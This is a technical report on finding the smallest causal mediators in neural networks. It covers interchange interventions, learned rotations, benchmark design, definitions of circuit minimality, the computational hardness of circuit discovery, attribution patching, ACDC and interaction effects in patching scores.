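# Finding the smallest causal mediators in neural networks with learned interventions

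## Mediators, interventions and the choice of basis

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. A causal mediator is a part of those calculations through which a change in the input changes the output. For example, a language model that continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are" must carry the difference between singular and plural from the noun to the verb, and any part that carries this information is a mediator. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what neural networks do by studying their insides, involves searching for mediators. Smaller mediators are more useful because they locate the cause more precisely.

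Researchers look for mediators by overwriting part of a network's internal state during a run and measuring how the output changes. What they find depends on which units they treat as parts. They can use units that the architecture already supplies, such as single neurons, or train a new set for the purpose. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by this choice.

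### The internal state as a vector

On a given input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each coordinate of the vector is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is the neuron's activation. Some authors use "neuron" only for the units inside one kind of block, but this report follows Mueller and colleagues in using it for any coordinate of an activation vector, which is more convenient here.

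Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for every token at every layer. Two kinds of component update these vectors. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Both add their results to a running total at the position they update, called the residual stream. The stream does no computation of its own but carries the outputs of earlier components to later ones. An intervention is applied at a specific location in this structure, called the site, such as the residual stream after layer 10 at the last token.

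A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The state's coordinate along a direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with fixed weights. Each neuron is a direction, with weight one on its own entry and zero on all the others. Several directions together span a subspace. A basis is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, whose coordinates together determine the state. The neurons form one basis. Rotating them all together gives another, in which the same state has different coordinates, and there are infinitely many such rotations. A subspace is called basis-aligned if some set of neurons spans it, but most subspaces are not basis-aligned.

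### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary of mediation comes from statistics, and the standard example is medical. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought the method to language models, borrows the example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, the patient's health is the outcome, and the aspirin is a mediator that carries only part of the drug's effect.

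In a network the treatment is an edit to the input, the outcome is some number computed from the output, and the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head, a subspace or a whole layer. Call the original input the base input b and the edited one the source input s, and write y for the outcome. For a mediator Z there are then three quantities:

- **Total effect:** y on s, minus y on b.
- **Indirect effect through Z:** y on b with Z set to the value it has on s, minus y on b.
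- **Direct effect around Z:** y on s with Z held at the value it has on b, minus y on b.

These are the definitions in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical treatment of interpretability methods. The order of subtraction is a convention, and the main formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues reverses it, so signs need checking before comparing numbers between papers.

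In the medical case, the indirect effect depends on how patients would fare without the drug if they still took the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so a trial can only compare averages over groups. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of the 2020 paper, that networks don't have this problem. An experimenter can run the same network on the same sentence as often as necessary, under any intervention, and record every outcome.

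The interchange intervention does this. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the value of Z, then runs it on the base input and, once the network has computed Z, overwrites it with the recorded value. The calculations that depend on Z use the new value, and everything else stays as it was on the base input. The indirect effect through Z is the resulting outcome minus the ordinary base outcome. Most papers call this intervention patching, or activation patching. Geiger and colleagues complain, with some justice, that authors also use "activation patching" for other operations, such as setting a neuron to zero. They keep "interchange intervention" for the case where the new value comes from a run on another input.

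A mediator is complete when its indirect effect equals the total effect. A full layer is always a complete mediator, because everything that reaches the output has to pass through it. If one copies the layer's entire state from the source run, at all token positions, the network gives exactly the output it would have given on the source input. Mueller and colleagues describe a full layer as a causal bottleneck for this reason. This result holds for any network and any task, so it is uninformative. It is harder to find a much smaller mediator with the same effect.

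### Mediation in a language model

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigns a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that follows it, here about 0.14. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises the ratio to about 13.1. Because the ratio varies widely between sentences, they measured effects as proportional changes rather than differences. The total effect in this example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

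To find which parts of the model carry this effect, they patched neurons at the position of the profession word in 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In a separate experiment, on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, they patched the weights that attention heads use to direct attention from one word to another. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads their search picked were in two adjacent layers in the middle of the network. Patching about 4% of neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer above them.

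Both figures suggest that a small share of the units of each kind mediates most of what all units of that kind mediate together. But with 768 neurons per layer, 4% is still roughly 400 neurons, too many for an explanation that a person could hold in mind. In the longer version, Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on five more models. The pattern held in the two that, like GPT-2, predict the next word, and held less well in the three that fill in masked words. They also found that some components amplify one another's effects, which complicates any method that scores components one at a time.

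### What an intervention leaves open

Vig and colleagues took the model's own units as given and asked which of them mattered. Any intervention involves three decisions, including the choice of units, and researchers can make each one by hand or learn it through training.

Researchers can train a mask to select units. The mask assigns each neuron or attention head a switch, and an optimiser finds which switches to turn on so that patching the selected units has the intended effect. The mask selects among existing units without redefining them.

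Some methods train the basis, meaning the directions that count as units. Distributed alignment search, the best known of these, learns a rotation of the state and swaps some of the rotated coordinates.

Researchers can also vary the value that an intervention gives a unit. An interchange intervention takes the value from the source run. Other common choices are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or the original value plus random noise, and some methods train the value as well. This choice affects which components a search finds. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Setting it to zero may well lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" after a singular noun, even though the neuron has nothing to do with grammatical agreement in general. Swapping in its value from the same sentence with a plural noun would test the contrast between singular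 and plural and leave other information about the sentence unchanged.

Fixed and learned mediators differ in whether the basis is learned. A method can train a mask and still search in a fixed basis, and a method that learns a basis can still take every value it inserts from an ordinary source run.

### Two neurons and one direction

A small network shows how the choice of basis affects a mediator's size. Its state has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. On the base input, the state is (3, 1), so y = 4. On the source input, it is (2, 6), so y = 8 and the total effect is +4.

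| What is copied from the source run | State after patching | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (3, 6) | 9 | +5 |
| Both neurons | (2, 6) | 8 | +4 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (5, 3) | 8 | +4 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Neuron 1 alone moves the output in the wrong direction, and neuron 2 alone overshoots. Only the two together reproduce the total effect, so the smallest complete mediator in the neuron basis is the entire state.

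The fourth row patches the direction (1, 1)/√2. The base state's coordinate along this direction is (3 + 1)/√2, or 4/√2, and the source state's is (2 + 6)/√2, or 8/√2. Patching replaces the first value with the second and leaves the perpendicular coordinate unchanged. This moves the base state by 4/√2 along (1, 1)/√2, which adds 2 to each neuron and gives (5, 3) and y = 8. The output depends only on the sum of the two neurons. The coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 is proportional to that sum, so patching this one direction produces an output that requires patching two units in the neuron basis. The perpendicular coordinate is proportional to the difference between the neurons, so patching it, as in the last row, does not change the output.

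The same recipe works for a subspace of any size. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one, and h_b and h_s are the base and source states, the patched state is

h_b + V Vᵀ (h_s − h_b).

This is ordinary neuron patching when the columns of V are individual neurons, and it copies the whole state when V has as many columns as the state has dimensions. Geiger and colleagues define the general operation as a distributed interchange intervention, which translates the state into a new set of variables, swaps some of them, and translates back.

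The example also separates the three decisions. No mask over the neurons can yield +4 from a single unit, because it can only select neuron 1, neuron 2 or both. Allowing any value to be written into a neuron makes the task too easy. Setting neuron 1 to 7, a value it takes on neither input, changes the state to (7, 1) and raises y to 8, so a single neuron appears to be enough. The experiment shows that neuron 1 can raise the output, which is useful for controlling the network, but it doesn't show what the change from base to source passed through.

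The table also gives the direct effects. If we run the network on the source input but hold neuron 1 at its base value, the state is (3, 6) and y = 9, so the direct effect around neuron 1 is +5. Its indirect effect is −1, and the two add up to the total effect of +4 because y is a plain sum. In a network with non-linear steps they need not add up to the total, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they roughly do for the strongest attention heads in GPT-2.

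The example makes the learned direction look better than it is in two ways. First, we can read the right direction off the formula for y, but the later layers of a real network are too complicated for that, so training has to find it. Second, although the patch changed the activations along only one direction, it altered both neurons and put the network in a state, (5, 3), that neither input produces.

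### Why features need not line up with neurons

Researchers use rotated coordinates because individual neurons in real networks mostly do not seem to stand for one thing. Mueller and colleagues collect the evidence for this in their survey. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. One example in the survey is a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. An attention head has even more room for several functions at once, because its output is a vector of many numbers.

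One explanation is superposition. A layer with d neurons can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, a network can give each concept its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with little interference between them. Each concept is then spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

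Patching larger groups of neurons does not solve this problem. Suppose that in the two-neuron network the difference h₁ − h₂ carried a second piece of information used elsewhere in the network. Patching both neurons would give the right output but also change that difference from 2 to −4, whereas patching only the direction (1, 1)/√2 would leave it at 2. Even when a group of neurons is large enough to contain the feature of interest, patching the whole group also replaces everything else those neurons encode.

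Some experiments support this picture. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that found interpretable features along directions that match no single neuron. They also report a comparison by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which removing such directions reduced a model's bias significantly more effectively than removing neurons did. But single directions may not always be enough. Some language models represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks whose features no rotation isolates, because the information lies in a vector's length rather than its direction. Searching for mediators among rotated coordinates therefore assumes that the feature is linear. The survey describes non-linear features as real and under-studied.

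This greater freedom makes the search harder. One can patch each neuron in a layer in turn, but d neurons form 2ᵈ − 1 non-empty sets, which for a layer of 768 neurons is a number with 232 digits. There are infinitely many directions, so an exhaustive search is impossible and an optimiser has to find them. The weights it learns are not part of the original network. Mueller and colleagues warn that the outcome can vary with the training set-up and with chance, and that a trained component can in principle learn a concept that the network did not contain.

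## Stating the task: input pairs, the output measure and what "smallest" means

Before searching for the smallest mediator, researchers have to choose the input pairs on which to patch, the number that measures the output, and a rule for when a smaller candidate is still good enough. Changing any of these choices can change which mediator counts as smallest, even in a network with two units.

### Choosing the input pairs

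Patching can only reveal the effect of what differs between the base and the source, so the choice of pairs largely determines which behaviour is being studied. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mediators. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". If the source input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines how the network prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name at all. *MIB* therefore fixes the source inputs for every base input, so that scores for different methods refer to the same task.

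A multiple-choice task in MIB shows how much the choice of input pairs matters. The prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour and four answers: A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. brown. The hypothesis is that the network first works out the position of the right answer (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position (D). An experimenter who has found a part of the network that affects the answer wants to know whether it carries the position or the letter. The table gives the expected output after patching in each case, for three possible source inputs.

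| Source input | Answer on the source | If the part carries the position | If the part carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown second, letters A, B, C, D | B | B | B |
| Brown fourth, letters Q, R, S, T | T | D | T |
| Brown second, letters Q, R, S, T | R | B | R |

With the first source, both hypotheses predict B, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. The second source separates them, but the position hypothesis predicts D, which the network also outputs without a patch, so a part that does nothing would pass as carrying the position. Only the third source, which changes both position and letters, gives a different output for each case: D for an irrelevant part, B for the position and R for the letter.

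The mix of pairs matters too. In MIB's addition task, the variable is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. A randomly chosen source leaves the predicted answer unchanged about half the time, so patching an irrelevant part would look right on about half the random pairs. MIB therefore combines random pairs with an equal number of pairs on which the answer has to change.

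The opposite mistake is to use only pairs on which the output should change, because an intervention that copies too much can then score well. Another MIB task concerns the country, continent and language of a city. Half its base prompts are about the attribute the experimenter is trying to swap, and the other half are about a different attribute, which should not change. Whole-state patching copies all the attributes together, so it does badly on this mixture.

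In these single-variable tests, MIB also drops every example where the model answers the base or the source input incorrectly. The results are therefore evidence about how the network gets the task right, and its errors may have other causes.

### Measuring the output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The most common output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer on the base input minus the logit of the right answer on the source input. It is positive when the base answer has the higher logit and negative once a patch has reversed the order. It equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, and a patch that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change it. One weakness is that it may also stay the same when a patch makes some third token the most likely answer.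 Mueller and colleagues accept in MIB that no measure is perfect and choose this one based on earlier experiments.

The logit difference measures how much a part matters without showing what the part contributes. To test that, the experimenter needs a high-level causal model, which is a small explicit algorithm with named variables. For the multiple-choice task it has three: the input text, the position of the right answer, and the answer letter. Running the algorithm on the base input with the position taken from the source input gives a prediction, as in the table above. The network then undergoes the matching intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

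IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ H(b; X ← s) = N(b; Z ← s) ]

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in a dataset D. H(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable X is set to its value on s. N(b; Z ← s) is the network's output on b when the mediator Z is set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues note that when the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the network's answers and the algorithm's. They illustrate the full measure with a small hand-built network. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it should output True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether that pair matches, and each variable corresponds to four neurons. Three shapes in four places make 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 base-source pairs.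 The network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, so its IIA is 1. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its IIA is an estimate from the pairs the experimenter chose.

IIA also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer came to being right. For the sentence about Mary and John, MIB uses an algorithm that predicts a logit difference instead of a word, and scores methods by the squared error of that prediction. Other formal ways to compare a network with a simpler algorithm exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the field has not agreed on when to use each.

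### Keeping a part or corrupting it

When the mediator is a set of components, researchers usually call it a circuit, and they often include the connections between components, called edges. In this work, the original input is called clean and the edited input corrupted, and patching can go in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the usual names for the two directions. Noising is an interchange intervention with the clean input as the base. Denoising uses the corrupted input as the base and restores a component's clean value.

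This allows two tests of a set. An experimenter can keep the set at its clean values, corrupt everything else and check that the output stays the same, or corrupt only the set and check that the output changes. The two tests measure different things. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and the output y = max(A, B), with both units at 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The set {A} passes the first test, because y stays at 1 when only B is corrupted. It fails the second, because y also stays at 1 when only A is corrupted.

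| Units corrupted | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping either A or B and corrupting the other preserves the output. The smallest set under the keep test therefore has one unit, and A and B are equally good choices. Under the corrupt test, corrupting one unit is not enough, because the output stays at 1 as long as the other is intact. The only set that changes the output contains both units.

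If the output were min(A, B), the results would be reversed. Corrupting either unit would break the output, and preserving the output would require keeping both. With values of 0 and 1, max is the logical OR and min is the logical AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover all the inputs of an OR, and denoising cannot recover all those of an AND. Both methods can handle a plain sum. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they are liable to miss part of an OR.

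This can arise from ordinary network parts. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, computes OR when x and y are each 0 or 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed such an OR, and none of the methods identified both heads.

The input pairs also affect the result, even though the network stays the same. If the experimenter adds a second pair, with clean values A = 1 and B = 0 and corrupted values of 0 for both, unit B fails the keep test and A alone becomes the unique smallest set. If the experimenter then adds a third pair, with clean values A = 0 and B = 1 and the same corrupted values, both units become necessary.

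It is sensible to report both tests. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a score called kill, which measures how much patching the circuit itself reduces performance, alongside MIB's measure of how well the circuit works when everything else is patched. It adds a third score that deducts the damage that patching one task's circuit does to other tasks. This correction is useful because corrupting a large enough part of any network will break almost any behaviour.

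### What counts as smallest

Suppose the experimenter has settled on a test and a threshold, so that every candidate set either passes or fails. "Smallest" is still ambiguous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six components. The network combines the components by XOR, under which two equal values cancel out:

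- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is x₂. A set passes if the XOR of its members equals x₂ on every input.

| Name | Requirement, besides passing the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
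| Subset-minimal | Removing any member or group of members makes it fail | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No other passing set has fewer members | v₁ |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} fails if any one member is removed, but v₁ passes alone because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. The pair {v₂, v₄} has no smaller subset that passes, yet it is still twice the size of the smallest passing set. A paper that calls its circuit minimal may mean any of these definitions, and a search that removes components one at a time has no general guarantee of satisfying a stricter one than the second.

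All four depend on which inputs are used to test the threshold. Hadad and colleagues ran the same removal procedure on small image classifiers, once checking each removal on sampled inputs and once using verification software to prove that the circuit stayed within a tolerance of the full network over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, sampling gave circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19.2% of them stayed within tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. The proven circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, so a weaker test can make a circuit look a little smaller than it should. Proving took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling.

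The natural measure of a subspace's size is its dimension, so the smallest mediator at a site is the subspace with the fewest dimensions that passes the test. Any set of neurons also spans a subspace, so at the same site and under the same test, the lowest dimension is at most the size of the smallest neuron set, and it can be lower. In the max example, the clean and corrupted states differ only along the direction (1, 1)/√2, so this direction alone passes both the keep test and the corrupt test, while a neuron set must include both neurons to pass the corrupt test.

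That comparison makes the subspace look better than it is, because the example has only one pair. For any single pair, the direction from the base state to the source state is a one-dimensional subspace, and patching it copies the whole difference. So if whole-state patching passes the test at a site, some single direction passes it too, however the network works. With n pairs, a subspace that contains all n differences has at most n dimensions and does exactly what whole-state patching does on those pairs. In a layer of 768 neurons, 100 pairs therefore always allow a subspace of 100 dimensions or fewer that passes wherever whole-state patching does. A low dimension is informative only if it is well below the number of pairs, or if the subspace also works on pairs that were not used to find it. MIB keeps separate test sets for this purpose, including a private one. In the task about Mary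 and John, the private set uses names that are absent from the public training and test data.

Counts in different bases are also not quite comparable. Picking one neuron out of 768 requires only a whole number between 1 and 768, whereas specifying one learned direction requires 768 weights. A single direction can therefore be a smaller mediator than a set of neurons but need a longer description.

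### Scoring a range of sizes

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and two methods can change places when it moves. MIB's solution for circuits is to measure faithfulness at many sizes. Let m(C) be the logit difference when the experimenter keeps circuit C and patches everything outside it, m(N) the value for the full network, and m(∅) the value with every component patched. The faithfulness of C is

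f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

If the full network scores 4, the empty circuit −2 and the circuit 2.5, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full network. The ratio can exceed 1 because some components push the output away from the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full network.

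Size needs a definition that works for edges, whole components and single neurons alike. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count. Each edge in the circuit that leaves component u counts as the fraction of u's neurons that the circuit includes:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

Here N_u is the set of neurons in u, N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit, and the sum runs over the circuit's edges. A component with ten outgoing edges and a quarter of its neurons in the circuit therefore adds 2.5 to the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of possible edges gives a proportion, k. Including a whole component counts all its outgoing edges, so this measure puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage to methods that select edges.

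Two areas then summarise the curve of f against k:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit–model distance) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where 0 is best.

The benchmark estimates both from circuits at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The two measures treat overshooting differently. A circuit with f = 1.2 raises CPR, but it adds as much to CMD as one with f = 0.8. CPR suits a search for the components that help with a task, while CMD is better for reproducing what the network does, including the components that hurt its performance on the task.

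Neither is well suited to finding the very smallest circuit, because the integral weights every percentage point of size equally, and sizes below 1% of the edges make up only about a hundredth of the range. Suppose one method's circuits are perfectly faithful from 0.1% of the edges upwards, while another's recover nothing below 1% and are perfect from there on. The first method finds a circuit ten times smaller, yet the two CMD scores differ by less than 0.01. The summary score in *Slaying the Hydra* gives more weight to strong effects from small circuits, so it is better suited to finding the smallest mediator.

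### How hard it is to find the smallest set

The search can be infeasible even when the task is well defined. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how its difficulty grows with the size of the network. Their theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, the plain feed-forward networks that also form part of every transformer, and treat each neuron as a unit. Given a network, a single input and a limit u, the basic problem is to find at most u neurons that still produce the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are set to zero.

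This problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. If the set has to work on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. Using values from other inputs instead of zeros doesn't make the problem easy, and neither does keeping the network shallow. Finding a small set whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete.

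Accepting a nearly smallest set does not make the problem easy either. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and ones that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail or run slowly.

They can efficiently find a quasi-minimal set, in which one neuron is known to be indispensable and many others may be dispensable. They argue that a well-known search method, the step-by-step removal in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, is well suited to finding such sets. They say such methods return useful circuits that often contain unnecessary parts.

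Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time, in a single pass, ends at a subset-minimal set if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. The XOR network breaks this condition, since v₁ passes alone but fails together with v₂. Any network with components that work against the right answer may break it too. Hadad and colleagues also describe a test that is monotonic by construction, but it requires proofs over continuous ranges of inputs and internal values, which current verification software cannot provide for the largest models.

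Under a monotonic test, they also connect the two sides of the max example. A set is blocking if no circuit that leaves out all of its members can pass. The smallest passing circuit is then the smallest set that shares at least one member with every blocking set. In the max example, the only blocking set is {A, B}, and the smallest sets that overlap with it are {A} and {B}, the two answers from the keep test. Finding this smallest set is itself NP-complete, but good solvers exist, and even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. In some of their runs on image classifiers, the circuit from simple removal was exactly as small as this bound, so no smaller passing circuit existed.

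The hardness theorems describe the worst case, and a trained network could have structure that makes its smallest circuit easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their theorems also concern choosing neurons from a fixed list, so they do not cover the continuous problem of finding the lowest-dimensional subspace.

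## Scoring components one at a time, and why this misses joint causes

No efficient method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, so most researchers score components one at a time. They patch each component (a head, feed-forward block, neuron or edge) separately, measure how much the output changes, and keep the components with the largest effects. The cut-off may be a fixed number of components or a minimum effect, which *Circuit Compositions* (2024) describes as the original practice.

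The shortcut needs one run per component instead of one per set of components, and it works well if the components' effects add up. It works badly when several components can each do the same job, as in the max(A, B) example, because they all get low scores. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this as a predictable bias of methods that test causes by changing them and watching the output.

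### Gradient approximations

Even one run per component takes a lot of compute when the components are edges. GPT-2 small, the smallest standard GPT-2, has about 32,000 edges under one common way of dividing it up, so scoring each edge on 1,000 input pairs would take about 32 million runs. Gradient methods reduce this to a small constant number of passes, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

The simplest of them, attribution patching, predicts the effect of a patch from a slope:

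effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here, a is the component's activation on the clean input, a′ is its activation on the corrupted input, and m is the output measure. The gradient ∂m/∂a, taken on the clean input, is the rate at which m changes with each number in a. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives this gradient for every component. Scoring the whole network therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per input pair. Once the activations and gradients are available, the formula takes one line of code, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

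Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the edge from a component u to a later component v. It scores the edge by multiplying the change in u's output by the slope of m with respect to v's input. That input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the same slope applies to every edge that ends at v. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k.

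Syed and colleagues also compared the predictions with real patches in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was poor (R² = 0.27), and the predicted effects were typically about twice the real ones. Even so, ranking by predicted effect recovered published circuits better on average than a slower method that used real patches. This surprised them, and they caution that the published circuits, which people found by hand, are imperfect.

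The approximation fails where the output is locally flat. Suppose m = min(x, 1), and a patch moves x from 3 to 0. The real effect is −1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the predicted effect is zero. Attention can behave like this when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. The problem affects every component if m is the KL divergence from the clean output, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so all its slopes there are zero. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference.

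Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope over T points between the clean and corrupted values. In the example, the midpoints of three equal steps are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, where the slopes are 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying their average, 1/3, by the change of −3 gives the correct −1. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends midpoints because the error then shrinks with 1/T² instead of 1/T, without extra computation. The edge version, EAP-IG, is usually run along a straight line between the two whole inputs, so all the components change together.

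### Greedy pruning

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes ACDC, an older alternative that removes edges step by step. ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it temporarily replaces each incoming edge in turn with its corrupted value and measures how much further the output distribution moves from the original. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

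On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the number of edges it keeps depends heavily on the threshold. In the model that completes documentation, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 of 1,377 edges and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. The order in which the algorithm visits the edges also affected one experiment.

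ACDC leaves removed edges corrupted, so it tests each edge against what is left of the network. In the max(A, B) example, it removes the first unit it tests, because the other keeps the output at 1, and then keeps the second. One-at-a-time scoring gives both units a score of zero, so a researcher who drops everything with a zero score would drop both, and the output would fall to 0. ACDC avoids this mistake but finds only one of the two causes, and it needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution scores to discard most edges and running ACDC on the rest.

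### The interaction hidden in a patching score

Exact patching also has the problem with joint causes, so better approximations don't solve it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the problem arises because a component's effect can depend on information that bypasses it. In a transformer, information can always bypass a component through the residual stream or through other components in the same layer.

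Write y₁₁ for the output on the clean input and y₀₀ for the output on the corrupted one. The first index refers to the input on which the network runs, and the second to the input from which the component's value comes. So y₁₀ is the output of a clean run with a corrupted component, and y₀₁ that of a corrupted run with a clean component. Then:

- **Noising effect** = y₁₁ − y₁₀
- **Pure indirect effect** = y₀₁ − y₀₀, which denoising measures
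- **Interaction** = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Adding the last two lines gives the first, so the noising effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network also runs on the clean input, and negative if the effect is smaller.

The table shows this applied to unit A in three small networks. Both units are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

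| Output | y₁₁ | y₁₀ | y₀₁ | y₀₀ | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

For max(A, B), noising either unit has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Either unit can produce the whole output by itself, but the interaction between them exactly cancels that unit's individual effect.

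Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), but much of the literature on causal inference uses that name for the pure indirect effect and calls the noising effect the total indirect effect. The general definition of an indirect effect given earlier yields the pure effect when the base input is corrupted and, with the sign reversed, the noising effect when the base input is clean.

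### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on how sharply the rest of the network bends. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. Expanding each of the four outputs around the corrupted state, to second order, gives terms that mostly cancel. What remains is

interaction ≈ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which measures its curvature. It follows that the interaction can be no larger than κ · ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖, where κ is the greatest curvature anywhere between the four states. For example, if the output is (A + B)² and both units go from 0 to 1, the second derivative is 2 and the interaction is 2 · 1 · 1 = 2. The definition gives the same answer, 4 − 1 − 1 + 0. The bound doesn't cover max(A, B), which has a sharp corner where A equals B, but it does cover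 smooth networks such as GPT-2.

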